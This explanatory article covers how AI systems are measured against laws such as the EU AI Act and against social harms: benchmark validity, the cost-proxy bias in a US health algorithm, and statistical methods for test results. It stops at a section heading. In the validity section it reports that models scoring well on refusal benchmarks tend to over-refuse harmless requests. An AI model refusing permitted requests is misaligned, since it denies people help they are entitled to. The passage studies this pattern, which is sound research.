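# Measuring AI systems against laws and social harms

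## What it means to measure an AI system against the law

Measuring an AI system against the law means gathering evidence on whether the system, or the organisation behind it, complies with the laws that apply to it. Many laws apply to AI systems that sort job applications, set the terms of loans, help doctors read scans or answer questions from the public. Some are far older than AI, such as the rules against discrimination in employment, which apply to a computer program much as they would to a written examination. Others, most notably the European Union's AI Act of 2024, address AI by name. The evidence may come from a test run on a computer, a comparison of outcomes between groups, an experiment with human users, a survey, or an audit of a company's records. Researchers use the same methods to study social harms, including those that break no law, and a system can also break the law without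 harming anyone.

### What a benchmark score means

The best-known instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is "exact match", which counts an answer only if it equals the correct one. A model that gets 95% of the problems right has shown that it can solve problems of that sort. The score supports the broader claim that the model can reason only to the extent that the problems represent reasoning in general, which is the question of validity.

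Drawing a legal conclusion from a benchmark score requires additional inference. Discrimination law concerns what happened to applicants, tenants or patients, and benchmarks seldom include any such people. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. A model that is right 95 times in 100 may also make most of its mistakes about one group of people, which an average score would hide. Finally, a score covers only what the benchmark tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the large-scale risks that the AI Act names, and found none that tested the capabilities central to a loss of human control over AI.

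### The model, the product and the use

A tester can examine a model, a product, or a product in use. The model is the trained network on its own, such as a large language model that a researcher questions directly. The product is the model plus whatever a company adds to it, such as instructions, filters, databases, cut-off scores and a user interface. The product in use also includes the people who use it and the workload and habits of their institution. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the first two, using "model" for the component apart from any deployment and "system" for a model within an application.

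Test results do not carry over from a model to a product built on it, or from the product to the way people use it. Suppose a company builds a tool for screening CVs on top of a general language model. The model may rate the CVs of men and women alike, but the product may still favour men because the company has set it to score unbroken employment more highly. Even if the product ranks candidates fairly, hiring can be skewed if recruiters open only the first twenty CVs and make exceptions for candidates who remind them of themselves. Conversely, a model prone to stereotyping may do little damage in a product that uses it only to correct spelling.

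Research has concentrated on the objects that are easiest to access, the model and its output. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers. About 57% of the measures assessed the model, 43% its output and 25% the interaction between users and output (a measure could count more than once). None of the papers traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users later experienced. The review covered computing literature collected up to February 2024, so it leaves out fieldwork by sociologists and lawyers and anything newer. The gap is still striking, because many of the papers gave preventing harm as a reason for measuring.

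An approach that examines people as well as software is usually called "sociotechnical". *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recounts a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona that shows the need for this approach. A self-driving car's software detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to establish whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over when the software failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Testing the software alone might have exposed its failure to identify the woman, but it could not have exposed the operator's alleged inattention.

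Sociotechnical research has a long history, but the scheme that evaluators of generative AI now commonly cite dates from October 2023, when Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed three levels of evaluation. They borrowed from safety engineering the principle that harm in a complex system often comes from the interaction of its parts, so that checking each part separately is not enough. Misinformation is their running example:

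- At the level of *capability*, testers examine the technical system, its outputs and its training data. They can establish how often it produces false statements.
- At the level of *human interaction*, they study people. Whether anyone believes a false statement depends on who is reading, for what purpose, and whether the product labels its output as synthetic.
- At the level of *systemic impact*, they study effects on society, the economy or the environment, such as a decline of trust in news media. These depend on matters outside the product, including the presence of institutions that check facts, and may be too small to detect in any single user.

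Evaluations at the three levels can happen in any order. An economist can forecast effects on employment before a product exists, and a developer can keep testing capabilities after release. The levels also don't correspond exactly to the three objects. Tests of a model and of a product's filters both belong to the capability level, while a study of a diagnostic tool in one hospital may belong to both of the other levels, since Weidinger and colleagues count effects on the provision of care as systemic. Most of the evaluations they found in 2023 were at the capability level. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label data, restates the three levels unchanged.

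### Three kinds of legal duty

What a tester should look for also depends on what the law demands, and some duties require a particular result. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited companies from marketing a system that generates realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the safeguards are inadequate. A tester can check this directly by trying to make the system produce such images. But under the preamble to the new rule, safeguards are acceptable if they "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, so the tester has to measure how often the system fails, and somebody must decide what rate is low enough.

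Other duties require a process. Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system (the body that develops it and puts it on the market) must identify risks, evaluate them and act on them throughout the system's life. The evidence of compliance consists of plans, records and corrections, and a benchmark score is at most one item of it. A company can keep excellent records and still release something harmful. Coglianese and Crum nonetheless prefer duties of this kind, because AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. They point out that a ban on using race as a variable achieves little if the model infers race from postcodes. They accept ordinary performance tests for narrow products, such as an AI-assisted brake. Their evidence that process duties reduce harm comes from air pollution and food safety. It is reasonable to expect the same benefit for AI, but their evidence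 doesn't show it directly.

The remaining kind of duty is disclosure. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. An inspector can quickly check whether a chatbot displays the notice, but it takes an experiment to find out whether users take it in. A chatbot that displays the notice may also still give very bad advice.

### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act applies different rules to different risks. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices. The next tier, high-risk systems, covers both stand-alone systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and safety components in products already subject to EU safety law, such as toys and medical devices. A provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight, and must complete a conformity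 assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the rules before sale. The deployer, such as an employer or bank that uses the system, has separate duties. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have their own chapter, with extra obligations for those that pose systemic risks. The disclosure duties in Article 50 apply across these categories.

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The harmonised standards, technical documents that spell out how to comply, were late, and so were the national authorities that were to supervise the system. According to the law firm Cooley, companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the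 EU AI Act* and the amended text give the following dates.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original list of prohibited practices; duties on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties of Article 50; start of enforcement for rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems marketed before 2 August 2026 |
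| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems built into products |
| 2 August 2030 | Requirements for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, the part of the Act that calls for the most measurement does not yet bind anyone. Even after the deadlines, it will not cover every system. For example, a hiring tool that a company first markets in November 2027 stays outside the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities.

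A less noticed amendment to the AI Act makes measurement easier. To compare outcomes between ethnic groups, for example, an auditor needs to know people's ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. The European Union has now extended that permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models, but it has not required them to check for bias.

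### Who measures, and with what access

Developers have the most information about an AI system because they hold the model, its training data and often its usage logs. Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, give developers the primary responsibility for testing capabilities. They consider application makers best placed to study users, and governments and civic groups often best placed to study effects on society.

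Developers' reporting gives some reason for caution about this division of labour. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that accompanied new models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. They scored the detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 to 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of the gap probably comes from the sampling, because the study included developers' reports even if they evaluated nothing, but searched for outside work that contained evaluations. The scores also measure detail, and a bad study can be very detailed. But developers' reporting on environmental impact fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023, even though they had evidently known how to do it before. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation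 forces us".

Academics and campaign groups mostly work from outside. They can question a public product as any customer can, and they can study a model closely if its developer has released the weights, the numbers that training produces. Campaign groups may also gather testimony from people who believe a system has wronged them. But even skilled outsiders cannot discover facts that only the developer holds, such as how much computing power training used or how much the workers who labelled the data were paid. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned that labour, and outside studies added almost nothing. Paid auditors, who get some of their work from New York City's law on hiring tools, may have more access, but what they see depends largely on what the client gives them.

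The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, may order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, require it to preserve data, inspect its premises, and appoint independent experts and auditors. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) likens these powers, which include periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, to those of competition regulators. They extend, with exceptions, to systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and to systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through those authorities when their work requires it. This right does not extend to universities or campaign groups.

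### From a legal term to a decision

Anyone who measures an AI system against the law goes through the same steps: legal term, construct, instrument, data, estimate, threshold, decision. For example, an investigator might receive a complaint that a screening tool disadvantages women. The legal term is discrimination. Hiring data don't record discrimination directly, so she substitutes a construct, a more definite concept that can be tested. Here the construct is unequal chances of an interview. The instrument is the procedure that turns the construct into numbers. She chooses the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Her data are one employer's records for a year, in which 60 of 400 female applicants and 100 of 500 male applicants got interviews. The rates are 15% and 20%, so the estimate is 0.75. Her threshold is the American rule of thumb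 that a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. A regulator or a judge then makes the decision.

Another competent investigator could have chosen differently at almost every step, for example by comparing only equally qualified candidates or by pooling the records of every employer that bought the tool. Four more interviews for women would have raised the ratio to 0.80, enough to meet the threshold.

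In practice, some of these steps are missing. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an automated method for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, lists among its types of fault a metric unsuited to the kind of system, a result with no fixed acceptance threshold ("better than baseline"), and testing done only in the laboratory. Thresholds are often missing from the research literature too. Only 213 of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for judging deployed language models in light of the Act, treats measuring a model and interpreting the measurement as separate problems, and observes that researchers have worked mainly on the first. A judge given the ratio of 0.75 still has to decide whether the employer had a lawful reason for using the tool, which the ratio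 does not show.

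## Turning a legal or social concept into a measurement

The investigator in the hiring example went straight from "discrimination" to "unequal chances of an interview". Laws seldom define their terms precisely enough for anyone to count instances, and everyday words such as "safe" or "demeaning" are even vaguer. Political scientists and psychologists have long had the same problem with democracy and personality, which nobody can observe directly, and they have developed ways to define such concepts and check the results. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who evaluate generative AI should borrow these methods.

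### Four levels

The framework, adapted from a 2001 political science paper by Adcock and Collier, has four levels. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a term. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, tied to things people can observe. The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that applies the definition, such as instructions for human raters, an automatic classifier or a scoring rule. The *measurements* are the results. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, called them "instance-level measurements" because each belongs to a single item, such as one answer from a chatbot.

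The paper's running example is text that demeans social groups. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot produces such text. At the first level, the company chooses which concept to measure. Demeaning text overlaps with hostile text, but a friendly answer can still be patronising, and a company that measures only hostility will miss it.

At the second level the company has to say which groups and which kinds of text it means. Wallach and colleagues pick women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They start from a published definition that covers dehumanising or offensive associations and threats to people's sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too loose for counting, so they take patterns that a reader can recognise from research in linguistics and social psychology, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The number of times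 a pattern occurs in an answer is an *indicator*, and the answer's score is the sum of its indicators. Adding them up is also a choice, because it gives an answer with two mild remarks a higher score than an answer with one vicious remark.

At the third level, the company mainly has to choose who does the counting. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups may notice things outsiders miss, and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) cost least but need more training. The company also has to write instructions with examples and counterexamples, and test them.

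At the fourth level, the raters score actual answers, and the company must choose which answers to have scored. The raters might find three demeaning remarks in 1,000 ordinary conversations and ninety in 1,000 conversations with users trying to provoke the chatbot. Both counts could be correct, but the company would be wrong to report either as the chatbot's general tendency.

Separating the definition from the instrument lets people without technical training object to the definition. Disabled people could point out, for instance, that the list of patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational". They would have a much harder time finding that omission inside a classifier.

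Designers of AI benchmarks often skip the second level. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, define stereotypes only in general terms and rely on crowdworkers to interpret the definitions. One worker may count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype and another may not, so it is unclear what the score measures.

The same problem arises in copyright and privacy disputes, where lawyers want to know whether a model reproduces its training data. Someone must first decide whether a match of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) is enough or whether it takes 50, whether a translation counts, and whether to include passages that only a determined attacker could extract. Each decision changes the measured rate, which strengthens or weakens one side's case.

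### Kinds of validity

A company that has counted demeaning remarks can't check whether its count is correct, because there is no agreed list of such remarks to compare it with. Getting the same count each time isn't enough either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce its score while missing much of the concept. Wallach and colleagues therefore recommend gathering several kinds of evidence, which social scientists call kinds of validity.

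*Face validity* is whether a measure looks reasonable to someone who reads it. DecodingTrust-Fair, a bias benchmark, gives a language model a description of a person that includes race, gender, age and education, and asks whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. It counts differences between groups in the model's predictions as unfairness. A reader might immediately object that incomes do differ between these groups, so a better-informed model could score as more biased. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this objection: models that ranked higher on tests of knowledge tended to rank lower on DecodingTrust-Fair, and this relation was stronger than the one between DecodingTrust-Fair and other tests of bias.

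*Content validity* is whether a measure covers the important parts of the concept. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% examine a model's response to single messages. Such a test cannot show how a chatbot deals with a user who reveals a serious problem gradually over a long conversation.

A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same concept. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They set aside eight benchmarks that distinguished poorly between models or had formatting problems. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge mostly agreed with one another. Benchmarks of bias, or of refusal (declining harmful requests), often agreed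 weakly or not at all, and some pairs ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. These benchmarks may still be well made, since "bias" may refer to several unrelated things. But a company that tests its model on one bias benchmark learns little about how the model would do on another.

A measure has *discriminant validity* if it can be told apart from measures of other concepts. The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that the text does not say. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ followed their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. The average correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ also produces a separate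 bias score, but developers more commonly report accuracy, which is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A developer could therefore appear to have reduced its model's bias when it has only improved the model's reasoning.

A test's format can affect how models rank more than its subject does. In the same study, benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models alike, whatever they were meant to measure. After the researchers accounted for this, benchmarks meant to measure the same concept no longer ranked models more alike than other benchmarks did.

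A measure has *predictive validity* if it predicts something outside itself. High scores on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, for example, should predict success on new, similar school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues cite research in which models did markedly worse on new problems similar to GSM8K's, probably because their training data included the original questions. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but the drop suggests some published scores were too high.

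*Consequential validity* concerns the effects of measuring. Models that do well on refusal benchmarks tend to do badly on benchmarks of over-refusal, which test whether a model turns down harmless requests. This correlation shows the danger of rewarding developers for refusal alone, though it doesn't show that refusal benchmarks caused the overcaution. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, a company uses its count of demeaning text to suppress such text, which also blocks answers to people who want help writing about insults they have suffered.

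The seventh entry on their list is *hypothesis validity*, which is whether the measurements agree with something already known. If demeaning answers are a common cause of complaints but the company's scores show no relation to complaints, something is wrong with the definition, the instrument or both.

### How often designers check

The review by Bean and colleagues gives the broadest count of how benchmark designers handle these matters, covering 445 benchmarks from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, which implies that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar things, and 16.0% used statistical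 tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

The 53.4% figure is less reassuring than it looks because the reviewers accepted modest evidence, including arguments that a design captured users' intentions better. But a benchmark can be valid even if its designers didn't justify it. The counts describe what designers reported, so they can't show on their own that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, draws on them in reaching that conclusion. The experiments by Desai and colleagues are better evidence of actual failure, but they point to problems with only some benchmarks, especially in safety.

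Only 38% of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard. The rest rely on their designers' own idea of harm, which may not match what a statute prohibits. 79% of the benchmarks mainly or solely report the proportion of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinctions. A failure rate alone is a poor guide for a regulator who must put the most serious harms first. Yu and colleagues made their counts by hand and warn that they show trends and are not exact.

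### Time and cost

Developers have a reason to skip this work, because new models appear every few months and careful definitions, trained raters and comparisons with other tests take time and money. Some people told Wallach and colleagues that they had neither the time nor the budget to talk to social scientists. The researchers reply that anyone can write down an explicit definition without consulting a social scientist, and that doing so should be little trouble for those who already think about their assumptions. They recommend outside expertise most strongly where the results will inform high-stakes decisions. They also concede that changing the field's habits will take a lot of work.

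A good definition can remain useful after the model that prompted it has been replaced. What counts as demeaning does not change when a company releases a new version of its chatbot, so the company can reuse most of its work. Statistical checks may also remain useful. Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, and their findings held in both groups. The study took about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips, which are high-end AI processors. But the researchers have published their data, so the designer of a new benchmark can test it on a selection of the same models with fairly little computing.

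The objection is stronger against predictive validity. It takes a year to find out whether a score predicts complaints or injuries over the next year, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Wallach and colleagues also say that an evaluator should check validity again whenever an instrument moves to a new context, which adds work. A regulator could reasonably ask for a definition and a comparison with other tests before a product's release, and for evidence about outcomes later.

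### Predicting cost in place of need

The best-known case of a flawed measurement comes from American health care. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. Unusually for outside researchers, the team had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it had been trained to predict, and data on the patients' later health.

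The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Each year the algorithm gave every patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and it referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

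Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Diagnoses depend partly on seeing a doctor, but physical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

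This happened because the algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. It predicted spending well for both races. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs for each race would have found almost nothing wrong. But spending on Black patients was about $1,801 a year lower than spending on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including practical barriers to getting care, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of spending will understate the needs of Black patients.

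To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a selection in which Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next pair to be swapped was equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is closer to an ideal, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available to any algorithm in advance. Commentators often treat it as the result of giving the algorithm a better target, but the researchers tested better targets in a separate experiment. They trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict something different, and examined the patients each placed in the top 3%.

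| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs among those selected | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, while that group's share of all costs fell by about four percentage points. Doctors could have corrected for the scores when enrolling patients, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random.

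The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the bias by 84%, by their measure.

### Who chooses the construct

There were reasons to choose spending. The programme existed partly to save money, insurers hold good data on costs, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. If the programme's only purpose had been to cut spending, one could argue that the algorithm worked as intended. Obermeyer and colleagues could call its scores biased because they judged them against the programme's stated goal of helping patients with complex health needs. They could use their data to measure how far the scores departed from that goal, but not to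 determine whether it was the right goal.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit that begins after an institution has decided what a system should predict may certify an unequal policy and give it technical authority. They call this "bias laundering", though they don't assume that auditors intend it. For example, a welfare agency might commission a system to select claimants for investigation. An auditor could find that the system's error rates are equal for every ethnic group without asking whether the agency should be investigating those claimants at all.

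An audit's scope may matter more than its timing. Obermeyer and colleagues studied the algorithm long after the manufacturer had chosen cost as the target to predict. They exposed the mistake because they were free to question that choice and had the health records to test it. An auditor who had the same records but was told to check only the cost predictions would have had no reason to question the target.

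Ragnedda and Ruiu want every consequential audit to record who set the objective, which alternatives they considered, what would happen without automation, and why the chosen proxy represents the social goal. They also want affected communities to have a say before a system goes into use. The record is easier to require, because an auditor can establish who made a decision without judging whether it was just. Affected people may disagree with each other, which makes consultation harder. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), proposes a way to keep such disagreement visible. Her benchmark compares a model's answers with those that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey, and reports the differences without declaring any country's answers correct. This suits research on values better than it suits a court, which has to reach a verdict.

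Some existing rules cover the choice of objective. Under the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, organisations document a system's purpose and decide whether to go ahead with the system. The AI Act will require certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, including which groups a system may harm and how people can seek redress. It encourages deployers to involve those groups "where appropriate" but does not generally require this.

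## What test results allow one to infer

Even a well-designed test covers only a fraction of the questions users will ask a system, and the system may answer the same question differently the next time. Statistical methods show how much chance in the selection of questions and in the system's answers could have changed a score. They can also account for grading errors if someone has measured how often the graders are wrong.

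### The margin of error

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 80%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably produce a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a proportion p and n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 74.5% to 85.5%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true rate.

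Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions, so small tests often cannot show whether a model has met a target. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a model has passed an 80% safety threshold. If the model had scored 82% on 200 questions, the interval would run from about 77% to 87%, and the true rate could easily be above or below the threshold.

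The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong. If the 200 questions come in groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the test provides about as much information as 54 independent questions would. The margin then grows from 5.5 points to almost 11.

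### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed these problems in two documents early in 2026. The January document, a draft known as AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that accompanied the draft, acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective but recommends them to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) agrees with the draft that scores vary because a model's answers are partly random and because a different selection of questions might have been easier or harder.

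Whether the selection of questions matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes two estimands, the quantities that a statistic is meant to estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in it. If a model always gave the same answer to a given question, a single run would establish its benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain.

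An invented example shows the size of the difference. A model always answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, and has a one-in-three chance on each of the other 60. Its average is again 80%. An evaluator who puts every question to the model several times and averages the results would get these 95% margins, in percentage points:

| Runs of each question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
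|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.6 | ±5.5 |
| 10 | ±1.1 | ±4.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.2 |

Repeated runs remove the uncertainty about these 200 questions, but after the first few they add little to what the evaluator knows about other questions. The usual formula gives ±5.5 in the first row, which is right for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The choice between the two measures can also change the outcome of a comparison. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

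Most legal claims need generalized accuracy, because providers seldom promise good performance on one published list of questions. But the calculation covers only questions like those in the benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* treats inferences about the underlying concept as a separate question, that of validity.

### Modelling the questions

A plain average treats every question alike. Keller and colleagues compare it with a generalized linear mixed model, a form of regression that is well established in other fields but that AI evaluators rarely use. A basic version has one effect for each AI model and a random effect for each question. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that AI model i answers question j correctly, then

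log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = βᵢ + uⱼ, where uⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²).

The left-hand side, called the logit, converts a probability into a number that can take any value, so that the effects can be added together. βᵢ stands for the ability of AI model i, and uⱼ for how easy question j is. Statisticians call uⱼ "random" because they treat the questions as a sample from a larger population, in which easiness varies with a spread of σ. A model with βᵢ = 1.39 has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (uⱼ = 0), a 35% chance on a hard one (uⱼ = −2) and a 97% chance on an easy one (uⱼ = 2). Its generalized accuracy is its average chance over the whole population of questions, which is about 71% if σ is 2. This is below 80% because hard questions lower the model's chance more than easy ones raise it.

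Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model and the simpler methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model's confidence intervals were the narrowest. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, such as the bell-shaped distribution of difficulty in the equation above. Evaluators can check some of these against the data. But a company that needs to pass a threshold has an interest in choosing whichever method gives the narrower interval, so it should commit to a method before it sees the results.

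The estimates of difficulty are also useful in themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty estimated for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for AI systems, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, an auditor who uses such labels to choose a "hard" test set could choose the wrong questions.

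A mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other on whether logical arguments are valid. They tended to get the same table problems right or wrong each time, but their answers to any one logic problem were less consistent. This matters for safety because a company can warn users about a known set of failures or block the requests that cause them, but can't do either for unpredictable failures. The Princeton University researchers, who tested 14 models and ran each task five times, recommend that evaluators always report this variation. They found that reliability had improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy had risen steadily.

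Mixed models have begun to appear in tests of bias and safety. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses them to analyze results on benchmarks including BBQ, the stereotyping test described earlier. Its researchers gave models the same prompts under different search settings and in repeated runs. They included a random effect for each prompt, which prevents several answers to one prompt from counting as independent evidence. They also corrected for the number of comparisons in their main analysis. Without a correction, twenty independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm when there are no real effects.

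### Small samples

The usual methods need a fair amount of data, which can be expensive to collect when testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute note that running a single task may cost hundreds of dollars. Their software, HiBayES, fits hierarchical Bayesian models, which they recommend particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

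A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. In a hierarchical model, the estimate for each group also draws on results from related groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an agent succeeds at all four tasks in one area of cybersecurity, but at only about half of the tasks in several other areas. The four successes alone give an estimated success rate of 100%. If the other areas resemble one another closely enough to count as eight extra tasks with four successes, the pooled estimate is (4 + 4)/(4 + 8), or 67%. After 40 successes in 40 tasks, it would be 44/48, or 92%, because the 40 results from the area itself would outweigh the eight extra tasks.

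Pooling guards against reading too much into a few lucky results, but it can also hide an area where the system really does behave differently, which may be the area a regulator most needs to know about. With four data points, no method can reliably tell luck from a real exception, and the answer depends heavily on the prior and on the assumption that the areas are alike. Luettgau and colleagues see having to state a prior as an advantage because it makes the assumptions explicit. That helps a regulator only if the company discloses its prior and shows how the result changes under others. Luettgau and colleagues also consider the checks that such a model needs demanding.

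The result of a Bayesian analysis is easier to use than that of a conventional significance test. If a system answers 164 of 200 questions correctly, and the prior gives every accuracy rate equal probability, an evaluator can report a probability of about three in four that the system's true accuracy is above 80%. A decision-maker still has to decide how much certainty is enough.

### Rare harms

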